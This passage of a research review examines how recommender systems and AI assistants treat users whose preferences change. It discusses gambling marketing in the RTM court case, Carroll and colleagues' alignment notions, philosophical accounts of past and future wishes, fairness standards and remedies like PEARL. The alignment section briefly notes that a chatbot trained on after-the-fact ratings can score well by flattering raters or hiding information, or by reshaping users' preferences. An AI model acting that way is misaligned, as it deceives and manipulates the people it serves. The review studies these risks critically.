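*Caught in the Algorithm*, a personal account published by the Canadian eating disorder charity NEDIC, illustrates the second difficulty. The writer says that diet adverts had always been there but "reached a fever pitch" after she began working with a dietician, and that she was also noticing them more. Both are plausible. Searching for help with food might well attract diet advertisers, and someone who has just learned that diets are part of her illness will notice adverts she used to scroll past. Only a dated record of the adverts could show how much of the change was in what she was shown and how much was in what she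 noticed.

### Depression and suicidal crisis

A feed that learns from someone's behaviour during a suicidal crisis may still choose content based on that behaviour after the crisis has passed. Nobody seems to have published a study that tracks what a feed shows people as their suicidal thoughts rise and fall. The closest evidence comes from studies of people with mental illness who weren't necessarily in crisis when they took part.

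In *Unraveling Entangled Feeds*, Milton, Runningen and colleagues (2026) ran seven design workshops with 21 adults who identified as having depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Most used Instagram, YouTube or TikTok daily. Participants first arranged their experiences with feeds on a board by how often each happened and whether it was good for them, then designed a platform they thought would support their well-being.

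Participants had developed theories about how their feeds worked, but they struggled to connect what they did on an app, what it showed them next and how they felt afterwards. The researchers call this "entanglement". Some of the confusion may be justified, since Oh and colleagues found that recommendations can change for trivial reasons. A strange recommendation may therefore have no meaningful explanation for a user to find.

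The participants' designs included limits on how much they consumed, more direct controls, and ways to preserve the intention behind what they did. The last is the most relevant to preference instability. A person who watches a video about loneliness at two in the morning might want comfort, or might be unable to stop watching things that make her feel worse, and her watch time could be the same either way. The second case looks like a conflict between momentary choices and considered preferences.

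The workshops are good at revealing problems that an accuracy score would miss, but they are weak evidence that people with mental illness are worse off than others. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't examine anyone's feed. Participants also had to pass a test of their capacity to consent, which is proper but probably excluded some of the most unwell people.

Leaving may not be a realistic option for people in this position, whereas someone annoyed by a music service can cancel it. Milton and colleagues cite research in which social media was many people's best source of support, given the stigma of mental illness and the shortage of other help.

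The evidence on teenagers is about exposure to harmful content. *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, accuses YouTube of recommending eating disorder and self-harm videos to teenage girls and of failing to act on 81% of harmful eating disorder content. If true, this is a serious failure, but it would be just as serious for a girl whose interests had stayed the same for years, so it doesn't show that teenagers suffer because their preferences change.

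Researchers could test the crisis question by sending people phone prompts like Kleiman and colleagues' and collecting the same people's TikTok records, like those Griffiths and colleagues obtained. They could then match each rating of suicidal desire with the videos that came just before and after it. Both methods have already worked with seriously unwell people.

If distressing videos increased only after someone's desire to die had risen, the feed would be following the person's state. If the videos continued after the desire had fallen, the feed would be lagging behind that state. The prompts would have to be close together, like Coppersmith and colleagues' bursts, to catch short-lived states. The study would also need a plan for reaching participants who reported that they intended to act on the desire. Platforms already have the viewing records for such a study, but not the ratings.

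### RTM and Sky Betting and Gaming

One lawsuit describes in unusual detail how a company profiled a customer with a compulsion. The claimant, anonymised in court as RTM, called himself a "recovering online gambling addict" (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025). He sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming, alleging that they had used his personal data unlawfully and that their marketing had led him to gamble and lose more than he otherwise would have.

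RTM activated his account in April 2017 and at first received no direct marketing. On 26 July the company recorded a change in his marketing preferences, which he did not remember making, and the marketing began two days later. According to The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025), he received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018, nearly two a day even averaged over both full years. The emails offered free bets and prizes. He often deposited money as a direct result, and he lost £46,000.

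The company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes some of the models the company built from such data. One predicted whether customers who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that the marketing team could find those most likely to respond to encouragement. The team also used customers' responses to its marketing to adjust later campaigns, creating a feedback loop.

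These systems identified RTM as a "high-value" customer. The company's other measures, which were supposed to stop marketing to people at high risk, never flagged him. The judge explained that the financial triggers were set too high for a man of his modest means to reach, "even when he was spending all the money he could get his hands on" (High Court judgment, quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*).

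That failure resembles the problem with a shared learning rate. A single threshold for everybody will mostly flag rich gamblers, because poor ones can be ruined long before they reach it. A threshold based on what each customer can afford would have been more likely to flag RTM. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might be among those most at risk.

For most of the period, compulsion explains this case much better than an outdated preference does. The emails arrived while RTM was gambling compulsively, and he had overcome the problem by early 2019. The models don't seem to have been wrong about what he would do, and faster learning would only have made the offers better timed. By the judge's account, he had recognised at the time that his behaviour was harmful and out of control, so his considered preference already conflicted with his bets.

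However, the company noticed when RTM stopped using the platform, and treated the change as something to reverse. According to The Guardian, it was keen to "win back" his custom. A measure of catch-up time would not capture this, because the system was not slow to detect the change. Of the evidence from real platforms, this comes closest to the pressure to stay the same that Carroll and colleagues illustrated with their therapy chatbot.

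Gamblers can stop for many reasons, such as running out of money or moving to another bookmaker, and most businesses try to win back lost customers. The same newspaper report mentions a clearer case, in which the customers had explicitly said what they wanted. In 2023 the Gambling Commission, Britain's gambling regulator, fined the bookmaker Paddy Power £490,000 after it sent a promotional notification to customers who had signed up to exclude themselves from gambling.

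Flutter, which bought Sky Betting and Gaming in 2020, said that it had made "significant changes" since RTM's time as a customer.

The legal argument has mostly been about consent, which data protection law defines as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. RTM had clicked to accept cookies in 2017, and the company's records showed that he also ticked its boxes in April 2018, when new rules led it to ask customers for consent again. He did not remember doing so and said he would have ticked them to make the text go away.

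In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in the High Court that this was not enough. In her view, it also mattered legally what RTM had actually understood and wanted, and how autonomous his choices had been. She found that he had not given real consent and that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy. She called the case finely balanced and accepted that worse ones were easy to imagine.

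The Court of Appeal overturned her decision on 21 April 2026 (*RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, 2026). Lord Justice Warby held, and the other two judges agreed, that the test of consent is objective. A company must prove that the customer did something that signalled agreement, and that the agreement was informed, specific, unambiguous and free of pressure from the company or from the nature of their relationship. It doesn't have to prove what was going on in the customer's mind.

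Otherwise, Warby reasoned, no company could be sure of obeying the law, since any customer might have an addiction it couldn't know about. The problem would also arise outside gambling and addiction, for example if a customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had told them to. He also thought it unclear how impaired a choice would have to be before it stopped counting.

The court also corrected some of the facts, finding no evidence that information from cookies had been used in the direct marketing that RTM complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions. This makes the case more relevant to recommender systems, because RTM's profile was based mainly on his own bets.

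The objective test treats a tick much as a recommender treats a click, as an outward act that stands for a wish. The trial judge had accepted that RTM "wanted the direct marketing material – even perhaps craved it". She saw the craving as a reason to doubt his consent, while Warby took the same finding as evidence that he had subjectively wished to agree so that he could go on gambling.

The Court of Appeal said the case must go back to the High Court, where RTM's separate claim that the company used his data unfairly is still undecided. He also asked for a further appeal and received permission for part of it on 28 September 2026, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). One question he has raised is whether consent has a subjective element. No court has yet decided what compensation, if any, he should get.

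Warby left open two arguments for people in RTM's position. If a customer tells a company about a condition that casts real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might no longer count as unambiguous. This helps only people who recognise their condition and are willing to disclose it. It might also be unfair to process someone's data when the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne his will, but that depends on what a company can be expected to notice.

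A later case suggests this may not be much. After Luke Ashton died in April 2021, his family sued the gambling operator TSE Malta for failing to intervene in his gambling. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, reports that Mr Justice Swift dismissed the claim in November 2026. The evidence did not satisfy him that Ashton had a gambling disorder. He also held that an operator could probably foresee psychiatric injury only if it knew of a diagnosis or the customer's behaviour was so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. The summary comes from the chambers of two barristers who acted for the company.

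This was a negligence case, so it doesn't decide what would count as unfair use of data. But a test based on extreme behaviour is poorly suited to detecting a steady compulsion. RTM gambled regularly enough for marketing models to exploit, but the sums were too small to set off the company's alarms. An operator might more easily recognise that a customer was in trouble if they suddenly staked a month's wages in one night than if they had lost the same amount every month for years.

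## Ethical arguments: whose wishes count and what fairness demands

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal drew opposite conclusions from RTM's craving for marketing. Designers of recommenders and assistants face a broader version of this problem whenever a user's wishes change. They can serve what the person wants now, used to want, will probably want later, or would want on reflection. A system that serves one of these wishes well may serve another badly, so nobody can say whether designers treat changing users fairly until they choose which wishes to serve.

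Esther, an invented user, grew up in a strict church. At 22 she told her assistant to remind her about Sunday services and to encourage her to return to her faith if she ever voiced doubts. At 29 she stops believing. She still likes the hymns, and she hasn't told her parents. One evening she mentions her doubts to the assistant and asks what she might do with her Sundays.

### Eight notions of alignment

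Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem. In their model, a person has several possible "cognitive states", made up of preferences, beliefs and emotions, each with its own way of scoring what the system does. If one policy scores best by the standards of every state the person could reach, designers have no dilemma. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody must decide which state's scores count. Esther's case is ambiguous because she would welcome a reminder about Sunday's service only if she were a believer.

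The paper compares eight notions of alignment, each of which answers the question differently.

| Notion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores any objections the person had along the way |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
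| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they change | Often permits nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Can still reward quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
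| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Under initial reward, the assistant would follow the 22-year-old's instruction and urge Esther back to church. Under final reward, it could argue her into either faith or atheism, provided she ended up grateful. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can then score well by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

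Scoring an AI assistant by a person's initial preferences doesn't even reliably keep the person as they were. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though the later Derek would score every further step at −10.

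Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases users briefly and then makes them distrust its recommendations. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait, but it has time to benefit from changing someone like Bob, whom conspiracy videos turned into a believer.

ParetoUD, the most cautious notion, is the researchers' own proposal. A policy passes only if

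expected score of the policy ≥ expected score of doing nothing, for every state the person could reach

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it could not improve for one state without making it worse for another. With some invented scores, Esther's Sundays might look like this:

| What the assistant suggests | Believing Esther | Unbelieving Esther |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
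| Going back to church | +5 | −5 |
| A group for people who have left the church | −5 | +5 |
| A walk with friends | +1 | +3 |

Only the walk and silence pass, so the assistant suggests the walk. No version of Esther could complain of harm, but she gets no help with what is troubling her. If the walk weren't available, the assistant would have to say nothing.

Even with better mathematics, designers would still need to make a moral judgement. Carroll and colleagues show that the same scores can fit one story in which the influence looks sinister and another in which it looks desirable. If Bob were a child who hated his first reading lessons and later loved them, the numbers could be identical, but most people would want the lessons to continue. In the model, designers also already know every score and how people move between states, whereas real designers would have to learn both.

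The researchers are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends who change without a theory of how to do it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base a proposal on a similar idea. They argue that developers should align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with its user's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate what that ideal requires. A good assistant would presumably ask Esther whether her old instruction still stands. But her pastor and her friends outside the church might disagree about what else it should do, so the people negotiating would have to settle much of what the eight notions leave open.

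### Whether past wishes still count

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires clearly give no such reason, because they depend on the person still having them. Someone who wants to swim when the Moon rises, for example, probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Most of the desires that recommenders learn are probably conditional in the same way, as with Tom, who wanted grilling videos only for as long as he enjoyed them.

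Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice, paying regularly into a preservation fund, and wanting the city to survive even if he stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop. If the strength and duration of a desire matter but its date does not, his fifty-year desire could outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left, and it would be irrational to cancel the payments. Parfit uses this awkward result to argue against theories on which people should weigh all their desires equally, regardless of when they have them.

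A defender of such theories could reply that people may ignore a desire they lost by changing their mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds this plausible except in the few cases where people regard their change of mind as a corruption. Esther's request for encouragement wasn't conditional, since she made it for a time when she might have doubts. But it depended on a belief she now rejects, so by this argument she can ignore it, and her assistant has little reason to hold her to it. She still loves hymns, though, so the assistant would be wrong to delete everything religious from its notes.

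The question isn't closed. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, attributes to Parfit the view that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts his case for it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that past wishes sometimes deserve weight. He treats a person as a series of selves and has the present self decide on behalf of them all, using a weighted average:

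value of an option = sum over selves of (weight of that self × how much that self values the option)

Suppose Esther's old church asks her to play the organ at Christmas. Her earlier self would have valued this at 10, and her present self values it at −2. If her earlier self has a weight of 0.1 and her present self 0.9, the weighted total is −0.8 and she should decline. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, the total is 1.6 and she should accept.

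Pettigrew finds few rational limits on how people set these weights, but he thinks sacrifices can create an obligation. In his example, a grandmother put her painting and country walks on hold to educate her granddaughter Roshni, and hoped that Roshni would go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let her grandmother's hope tip a close decision. By analogy, people who have justly benefited from what their younger selves gave up are obliged to give some weight to what those selves wanted. Esther might be in this position if she now earns her living as a musician because she spent her teenage years practising for church.

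An obvious weakness of the analogy is that Esther changed her mind and Roshni's grandmother never did. Pettigrew replies that Esther's younger self didn't change its mind either, but ceased to exist with its values intact. This convinces only readers who accept that a person is a series of selves.

Even if Pettigrew is right, Esther should be the one to set the weights. A recommender's learning rate also weighs past choices against present ones, but engineers choose it to make predictions accurate, and it doesn't measure what she owes her younger self, who practised the organ.

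### Wishes that don't exist yet

A company with records of thousands of people who have left a church might predict that Esther will be glad in five years. Parfit's argument also applies to predictions like this. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will value security and wealth. If the young man thinks those later ideals are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as his current ones.

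L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Esther can't accurately imagine what life without God will be like for her, and in Paul's view she can't learn this from averages of other people's experiences. Paul suggests that people in her position ask whether they want to discover what that life is like. Pettigrew is more optimistic that people can use evidence to estimate what they will later value. If he is right, the assistant could help Esther by telling her what other people have reported after leaving, without steering her towards the outcome it predicts.

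Esther's later approval would not be enough to justify the steering. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021), someone firmly opposed to adopting a child gives in after the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. The new parent comes to love the child and, on learning about the methods, is glad the government used them. The methods therefore pass the "as judged by themselves" test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose for nudges, which are attempts to influence a choice without removing any options. An assistant that pushed Esther back into church could also pass this test, and so could one that pushed her into atheism. In a separate paper on nudges, Pettigrew looks for a better test based on his weighted averages.

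Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student might take a music appreciation class because she hopes to come to love symphonies, although they bore her now. How much she enjoys the class today is a poor guide to why she goes. Esther could be in the same position if she volunteers to find a sense of purpose outside the church and gets little from it for months. A recommender that learned from her enjoyment would soon stop suggesting volunteering. To help, it would need information about what she is trying to become, and she may be the only person who can provide it. Some aspirations turn out to be passing enthusiasms, so the system should also make it easy for her to abandon this one.

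### Keeping options open

In *The Opportunity Criterion*, the economist Sugden (2004) avoids choosing between selves by proposing a version of consumer sovereignty that doesn't require people's preferences to be coherent. The criterion is whether people can get what they want, and are willing to pay for, when they want it. Sugden's *Opportunity and Preference Learning* explains the idea of a person behind this proposal, someone who regards whatever they will want in the future as their own preference, even if they can't predict it and wouldn't approve of it now. On this view, the 22-year-old Esther had an interest in being able to leave the church, although she hoped never to do so.

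Christian Schubert objected that some people want fewer options. A smoker who is trying to quit, for example, may want cigarettes out of reach. Sugden accepts that such cases exist, especially with addictive products, but considers them exceptional. He also concedes that competitive markets handle such cases badly, because businesses sell people ways to bind themselves and then sell them ways to escape. Self-exclusion from gambling has this problem, since it works only if bookmakers can't accept the bets that the gambler later wants to place. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on a psychological theory of self-determination, calls Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient.

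Recommenders create another difficulty for it. A supermarket shelves its less popular products where shoppers can come across them, but a video feed may rank a talk by someone who left Esther's church 5,000th. She is free to watch the talk, but she will probably find it only if she knows what to search for. To give her a real opportunity, the feed would have to offer some chance of coming across things she hasn't asked for.

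In his defence of liberty, John Stuart Mill argued that because people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, they should act on their best current judgement while protecting their ability to revise it. He was writing mainly about free speech, but later readers have extended the argument to how people plan their lives. It implies that obstructing a legitimate change of values can harm someone even if they are content and every recommendation matches their existing wishes. On this account, a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it. Esther's change qualifies if she read, argued and made up her own mind, but not if a feed wore her down, whichever way it pushed her.

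A system can obstruct change without anyone intending it to. When schools measure learning by grades, pupils and teachers focus on what grades capture and may overlook curiosity or wisdom, and so miss the evidence that grades leave something out. A feed built around Esther's old interests could have the same effect, because she would never see what might have changed her mind, and nobody could tell from her clicks that anything was missing.

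Esther's assistant has notes about services and prayers, which are out of date whether or not her deepest values have changed. A sceptic might say that people's deepest values don't change, only their ideas about how to pursue them. Pettigrew illustrates this view with someone who prefers rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 but wants physical pleasure at both ages. Esther might likewise say that she always wanted to live truthfully and once thought the church was the way to do it.

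### When a new wish comes from illness or impulse

A system that always follows a person's newest wish may act on one caused by illness or brief distress. Two deathbed stories from Pettigrew show how hard this is to avoid. Bill has been an atheist all his life and is proud of facing death without religion. In his last hours he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican that she converts. She is fatally injured on the way home and asks for a priest.

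Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed and Bill's probably haven't. Bill's terror may be disrupting the usual link between his values and his actions, much as a craving does when someone who cares about their health eats chocolates. But the two life histories and the two requests alone would give software little basis for distinguishing the cases. This reasoning could also be abused, for example if Esther's pastor said that her faith is her true self and her doubts are the temptation.

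Time helps to distinguish temptation from a real change of mind. According to Pettigrew, in the standard case of temptation, preferences return to what they were once the situation ends. Someone who meant to spend five minutes on social media stays for thirty and then wishes they hadn't. Esther's doubts are more likely to reflect a real change if she still has them months later, whatever her mood and company. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her junk food and then demanded a burger, could well feel differently by the next morning.

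Illness is harder, because it can also last for months. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants up to identity and values, and argue that changes in them should be ones a person endorses on reflection. They point to accounts of informed consent in medical ethics that separate autonomous preferences from those caused by coercion or illness. Doctors assess a patient's capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time, so a diagnosis alone doesn't establish that the patient lacks it. Relying on the diagnosis would often mislead, since most of the depressed inpatients whom Ganzini and colleagues followed to recovery wanted no more life-sustaining care than they had while depressed.

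Software can't carry out such an assessment, but it can be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. If a user's taste in music changes overnight, a service can adapt at once, because a mistake means only a few unwanted songs. If a user asks to raise a gambling limit or delete ten years of photographs, the service can wait a day, and if it does this for everyone, it doesn't have to judge anyone's mental health.

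People who expect bad episodes could also leave instructions in advance, as some psychiatric patients do. Pettigrew warns that binding a later self may reduce that self's autonomy, and that a rule of always keeping to earlier plans would stop people from ever acting on new preferences. Alice's instruction was meant for a passing urge, so there is more reason to hold her to it than to hold Esther to hers after months of doubt.

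These arguments favour serving what people want now, on reflection. Past wishes matter mainly when the person still endorses them or left an instruction for a temporary state. Predictions are better used to inform people than to steer them.

### Equal accuracy

A separate question is how well a system must serve one person compared with another. The law leaves some room for a claim by people who change their minds, though a company might say it owes them nothing special because instability isn't a protected trait. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics including age, disability and religion or belief, and restricts neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Using a learning rate that serves people with a long-term mental illness less well could in principle be such a practice. But there is little evidence so far that any system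 does this, and the Act's ban on age discrimination in services doesn't cover people under 18.

A better reply, which doesn't depend on the law, is that almost everyone eventually changes their mind about something important, and few know when they will. A rule that protects people who change their minds therefore protects nearly all users at some time, including those whose preferences look stable now.

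Equal accuracy, the most obvious standard, works badly when people differ in their noise floor, which is how often they depart from their usual choice. Imagine a service that repeatedly guesses which of two options a user will pick. It has 900 steady users with a noise floor of 5% and 100 erratic users with a noise floor of 20%.

| Errors per 100 guesses | Steady users | Erratic users | Average over all users |
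|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 30 | 10.2 |
| Equal accuracy, at best | 20 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Equal distance from the noise floor | 7 | 22 | 8.5 |
| Nobody above 25 | 9 | 25 | 10.6 |

No system can make fewer than 20 errors for the erratic users, so equal accuracy means making at least 20 for the steady ones too. About one time in six, a perfect model would have to offer steady users the option it predicted they would reject. These extra errors don't help the erratic users. Their improvement from 30 errors to 20 comes entirely from a better model, and they would keep it if the steady users' errors stayed at 8.

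Comparing each group with its own noise floor makes more sense. By that measure, steady users get 3 avoidable errors per 100 and erratic users get 10, so the service has a real inequality to fix, though it is smaller than the raw gap of 22 suggests. But a company could count real changes of mind as noise and then claim that it had no avoidable errors left.

### Equal catch-up time

For people whose preferences have changed for good, a fairer comparison might be how long they wait for the system to adapt. Requiring similar waits would rule out some methods, such as counting all past choices equally, which takes more than 200 new choices to outweigh 200 old ones but only 21 to outweigh 20. Esther, with years of sermons in her history, would wait about ten times as long as a teenager who left the same church after a few months.

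The same number of interactions can take some people much longer than others. If a system needs 11 interactions to catch up with a change in preferences, someone who watches 50 videos a day waits less than a day, while someone who opens a recipe site every Sunday waits 11 weeks.

Faster learning also hurts stable users. In the earlier example of a shared learning rate, each person who changed their mind gained about twice as much from the higher rate as each stable user lost. But there were nine stable users for every person who changed, so the total loss was about four times the total gain.

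The objection that stable users would be worse off is therefore correct when everyone shares one rate. The higher rate is justified only if a given amount of error does more than four times as much harm to people who have changed as to everybody else. That is hard to believe for songs but easy to believe for betting offers sent to someone who has just stopped gambling. A service could use the higher rate only for subjects like gambling, alcohol and dieting, and stable users would then lose very little. They would also benefit, since they too may one day want to stop.

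### Equal benefit or a guaranteed minimum

Standards based on errors give a dull song and a betting advert equal weight. A standard of equal benefit would weigh each mistake by its effect on the person. If a wrong song lowers a listener's well-being by 1 point and a betting advert lowers a recovering gambler's by 20, one advert does as much harm as 20 wrong songs.

But benefit is hard to measure for people who are changing. If a system has persuaded someone to want less, or to want something else, they may say they are perfectly satisfied, like the parent in Pettigrew's adoption example. A standard of equality also sets no minimum, because a service that was useless to everyone would meet it.

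A guaranteed minimum deals with the second problem. A reasonable one is that personalisation should never leave people worse off, by their present considered preferences, than they would be without it. Suppose 60 of every 100 videos in Esther's personalised feed are unwelcome in the month after she loses her faith, compared with 45 in a plain list of popular videos. The service would then have to show her the plain list, or something better, until her personalised feed was no longer worse than that list. Like ParetoUD, this rule compares the system with a neutral alternative, but it is less restrictive because it doesn't give every possible Esther a veto. The neutral alternative needs care when the users are children, since a list of popular videos can include plenty that is unsuitable for them.

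A minimum for people in crisis seems to require finding out who is in crisis, which raises a privacy objection. A company would have to infer intimate facts from searches, messages or sleeping hours, and many of its inferences would be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 people correctly and 495 incorrectly, so about 85% of its flags are false. Any flag could also stay on a person's record for years after it is out of date.

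The best reply is that much of the protection doesn't require detection, because a service can let every user hide a subject, pause recommendations or slow down a risky purchase without asking why. A company that does draw conclusions about its users can limit itself to responses that do little harm if it is wrong, such as showing fewer betting adverts, and can keep those conclusions from its marketing team. Some companies, like RTM's bookmaker, already use the relevant data for marketing, so refusing to use it for protection would spare their customers very little intrusion. The privacy objection is much stronger for a company that doesn't yet collect such data.

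### Equal freedom to revise

The arguments from Mill and Sugden suggest judging a system by what people can do about its assumptions, rather than by how accurate those assumptions are. People are equally free to change their minds if correcting what the system assumes about them takes about the same effort for everyone, if the correction takes effect, and if no one has to disclose more than others do. The system also shouldn't try to win them back. RTM's bookmaker would have failed that last condition, however accurately it predicted his bets.

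Researchers could test this by setting up accounts with matching histories, having one drop barbecue, another a religion and another gambling, and counting the steps each needed and the outdated recommendations that followed. The test would not require estimating anyone's noise floor or diagnosing anyone. A service would fail if dropping gambling took six forms and dropping barbecue took one tap, even if its predictions were equally accurate for all three accounts.

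Users with stable preferences lose almost nothing under this standard, and they can also revise their preferences if they need to. But the standard is weak where people don't act, and someone in a suicidal crisis, for example, is unlikely to open a settings page. Freedom to revise therefore needs a guaranteed minimum, so that people who say nothing still get a service at least as good for them as one that knows nothing about them.

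## Trials of remedies: forgetting, resetting, asking and advance instructions

When people change their minds, software can discount their old behaviour, let them clear it, ask them what they want, or follow instructions they left in advance. Researchers have tested discounting mostly in simulations and advance instructions mostly in psychiatry, so very little of the evidence comes from people who changed their minds while using a real feed or assistant.

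### Forgetting by age

The oldest remedy is to count old behaviour for less. *Time-Aware Music Recommender Systems* (2020) describes two ways of doing this. A time window ignores everything before a cut-off date, and a decay function shrinks the weight of each rating as it ages, usually by a formula such as

weight = e^(−λt)

Here t is the age of the rating and λ sets how fast its weight falls. If the weight halves every 30 days, a grilling video that Tom watched in March counts for a quarter as much two months later.

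Forgetting harms users with stable preferences more when they visit less often. With that half-life, a daily visitor's whole history never carries more weight than about 44 fresh visits, and a weekly visitor's never carries more than about seven, even after ten years. Occasional users would therefore get noisy recommendations to allow for a change they may never make.

Yehuda Koren's 2009 model was more selective. According to *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015), it describes each person's taste as the sum of a stable part, a gradual change and an adjustment for each day. The daily adjustment can stop one odd evening from distorting the rest of a profile, but it can't predict the next one. Models of this kind predict ratings better than models that ignore time, though they need a lot of tuning. Better average accuracy also doesn't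 show that people whose tastes had changed benefited.

A preference's age is a poor guide to whether it is outdated. Tom no longer wants brisket but still wants recipes that take under half an hour, and a decay function reduces the weight of both preferences at the same rate.

### Forgetting by error

*PEARL*, published in November 2026 by two researchers at Amazon's cloud computing division, uses prediction errors to decide what to forget. The method picks one of several possible answers to a user's request and finds out only how the user rates that one. For each possible answer it has a predicted rating between 0 and 1 and an uncertainty, which is low for kinds of answer it has seen often. It also tracks how wrong it has recently been about each user:

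average error = 0.3 × previous average error + 0.7 × latest error

It then picks the answer with the highest score, where

score = predicted rating + 4 × average error × uncertainty

Suppose the system's average error for Tom is 0.1 when he gives up meat. It predicts that he will rate a brisket recipe 0.8, and he rates it 0.2, an error of 0.6. The average jumps to 0.45, and the bonus for uncertain answers becomes four and a half times as large. This makes the system more likely to recommend something it has little data on, such as a lentil recipe. If its next two predictions are each off by only 0.1, the average falls back to 0.13 and the experimenting mostly stops.

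PEARL forgets by raising its uncertainty. Each rating normally makes the system more certain about similar answers, but if the error is larger than the user's average, PEARL also adds back some uncertainty about those answers, in proportion to the square of the error. Tom's low rating should therefore make the system less certain about his preferences on meat without changing its confidence about unrelated matters. If the brisket recipe was also a quick one, the system will also become somewhat less certain about quick recipes.

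Errors often exceed the recent average, and the mechanism fired in about 40% of interactions. Average error also stays high for people whose answers are noisy, so the system may keep experimenting on them when their preferences haven't changed.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept the 5,011 interactions in which a person had four answers to compare and rated some much higher than others. To simulate a change of mind, they reversed some people's ratings, so that a person's favourite answer became their least favourite. They mainly compared PEARL with a "greedy" method, which also learns from new ratings but always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating.

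| Average rating of the chosen answers (0 to 1) | Random choice | No learning after the change | Greedy | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 0.554 | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 |
| 25% of users change | 0.548 | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 |
| 50% change | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 |
| 75% change | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 |

Most of the benefit comes from continuing to learn. When half the users changed their preferences, ordinary updating added 6 points, and PEARL added another 4 points, including 2.5 from selective forgetting. When three-quarters changed, a system that had stopped learning did worse than choosing at random.

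The researchers also tested more gradual change, in which 75% of users changed over the first three of ten rounds and then stayed the same. The greedy method led while people were still changing, but PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead, at 0.641 against 0.605. A version of PEARL without selective forgetting reached 0.639, so nearly all of the gain came from experimenting more rather than from selective forgetting.

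PEARL helped most with users who had been easy to predict. In the test where half the users changed, it beat the greedy method by 3.9 points for the third of users who had been easiest to predict, 1.9 for the middle third and close to zero for the hardest third. It is therefore a remedy for Tom, but not for someone whose preferences fluctuate or whose answers are noisy.

PEARL served users who had changed better, but stable users worse. In the same test, the greedy method's choices fell short of the best available answer by 0.355 for users who had changed and 0.190 for those who hadn't. PEARL's fell short by 0.227 and 0.240, a gain of 0.128 for the changed users and a loss of 0.050 for the others. Elsewhere the paper describes the two methods as performing similarly for unchanged users, but these shortfalls match the overall scores in the table. When nobody changed, PEARL did only 0.003 worse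 than the greedy method, which could be chance, so stable users seem to lose more when many other people are changing. On an ordinary service, far fewer than half of users would change at once.

The test is limited as evidence about real users. People had only about three usable ratings each, so the researchers went over the same ratings ten times. After the first pass, PEARL had no significant lead when half the users had changed, and it trailed by 1.3 points when a quarter had. Somebody who changes their mind and then uses an assistant three times might get no benefit from PEARL.

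Also, each simulated user in this test either reversed every rating or changed nothing. PEARL's main claimed advantage is that it keeps what is still true about a person, but no user changed only some preferences, for example by giving up meat while still liking quick recipes.

Simpler kinds of forgetting also did better than the comparison first suggests. When half the users changed their preferences, the best time window scored 0.560, barely better than chance, but it covered only 1,000 interactions across about 1,500 users, or less than one per user. A method that reset its confidence whenever errors rose too high did much better, at 0.621.

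### Resets and "not interested" buttons

Users can also reset their recommendations themselves. TikTok has let people refresh their feed since 2023. The feed then starts again as if they had just joined, though they still follow the same accounts. Instagram added a similar reset in 2024, and YouTube lets people delete or pause their watch history.

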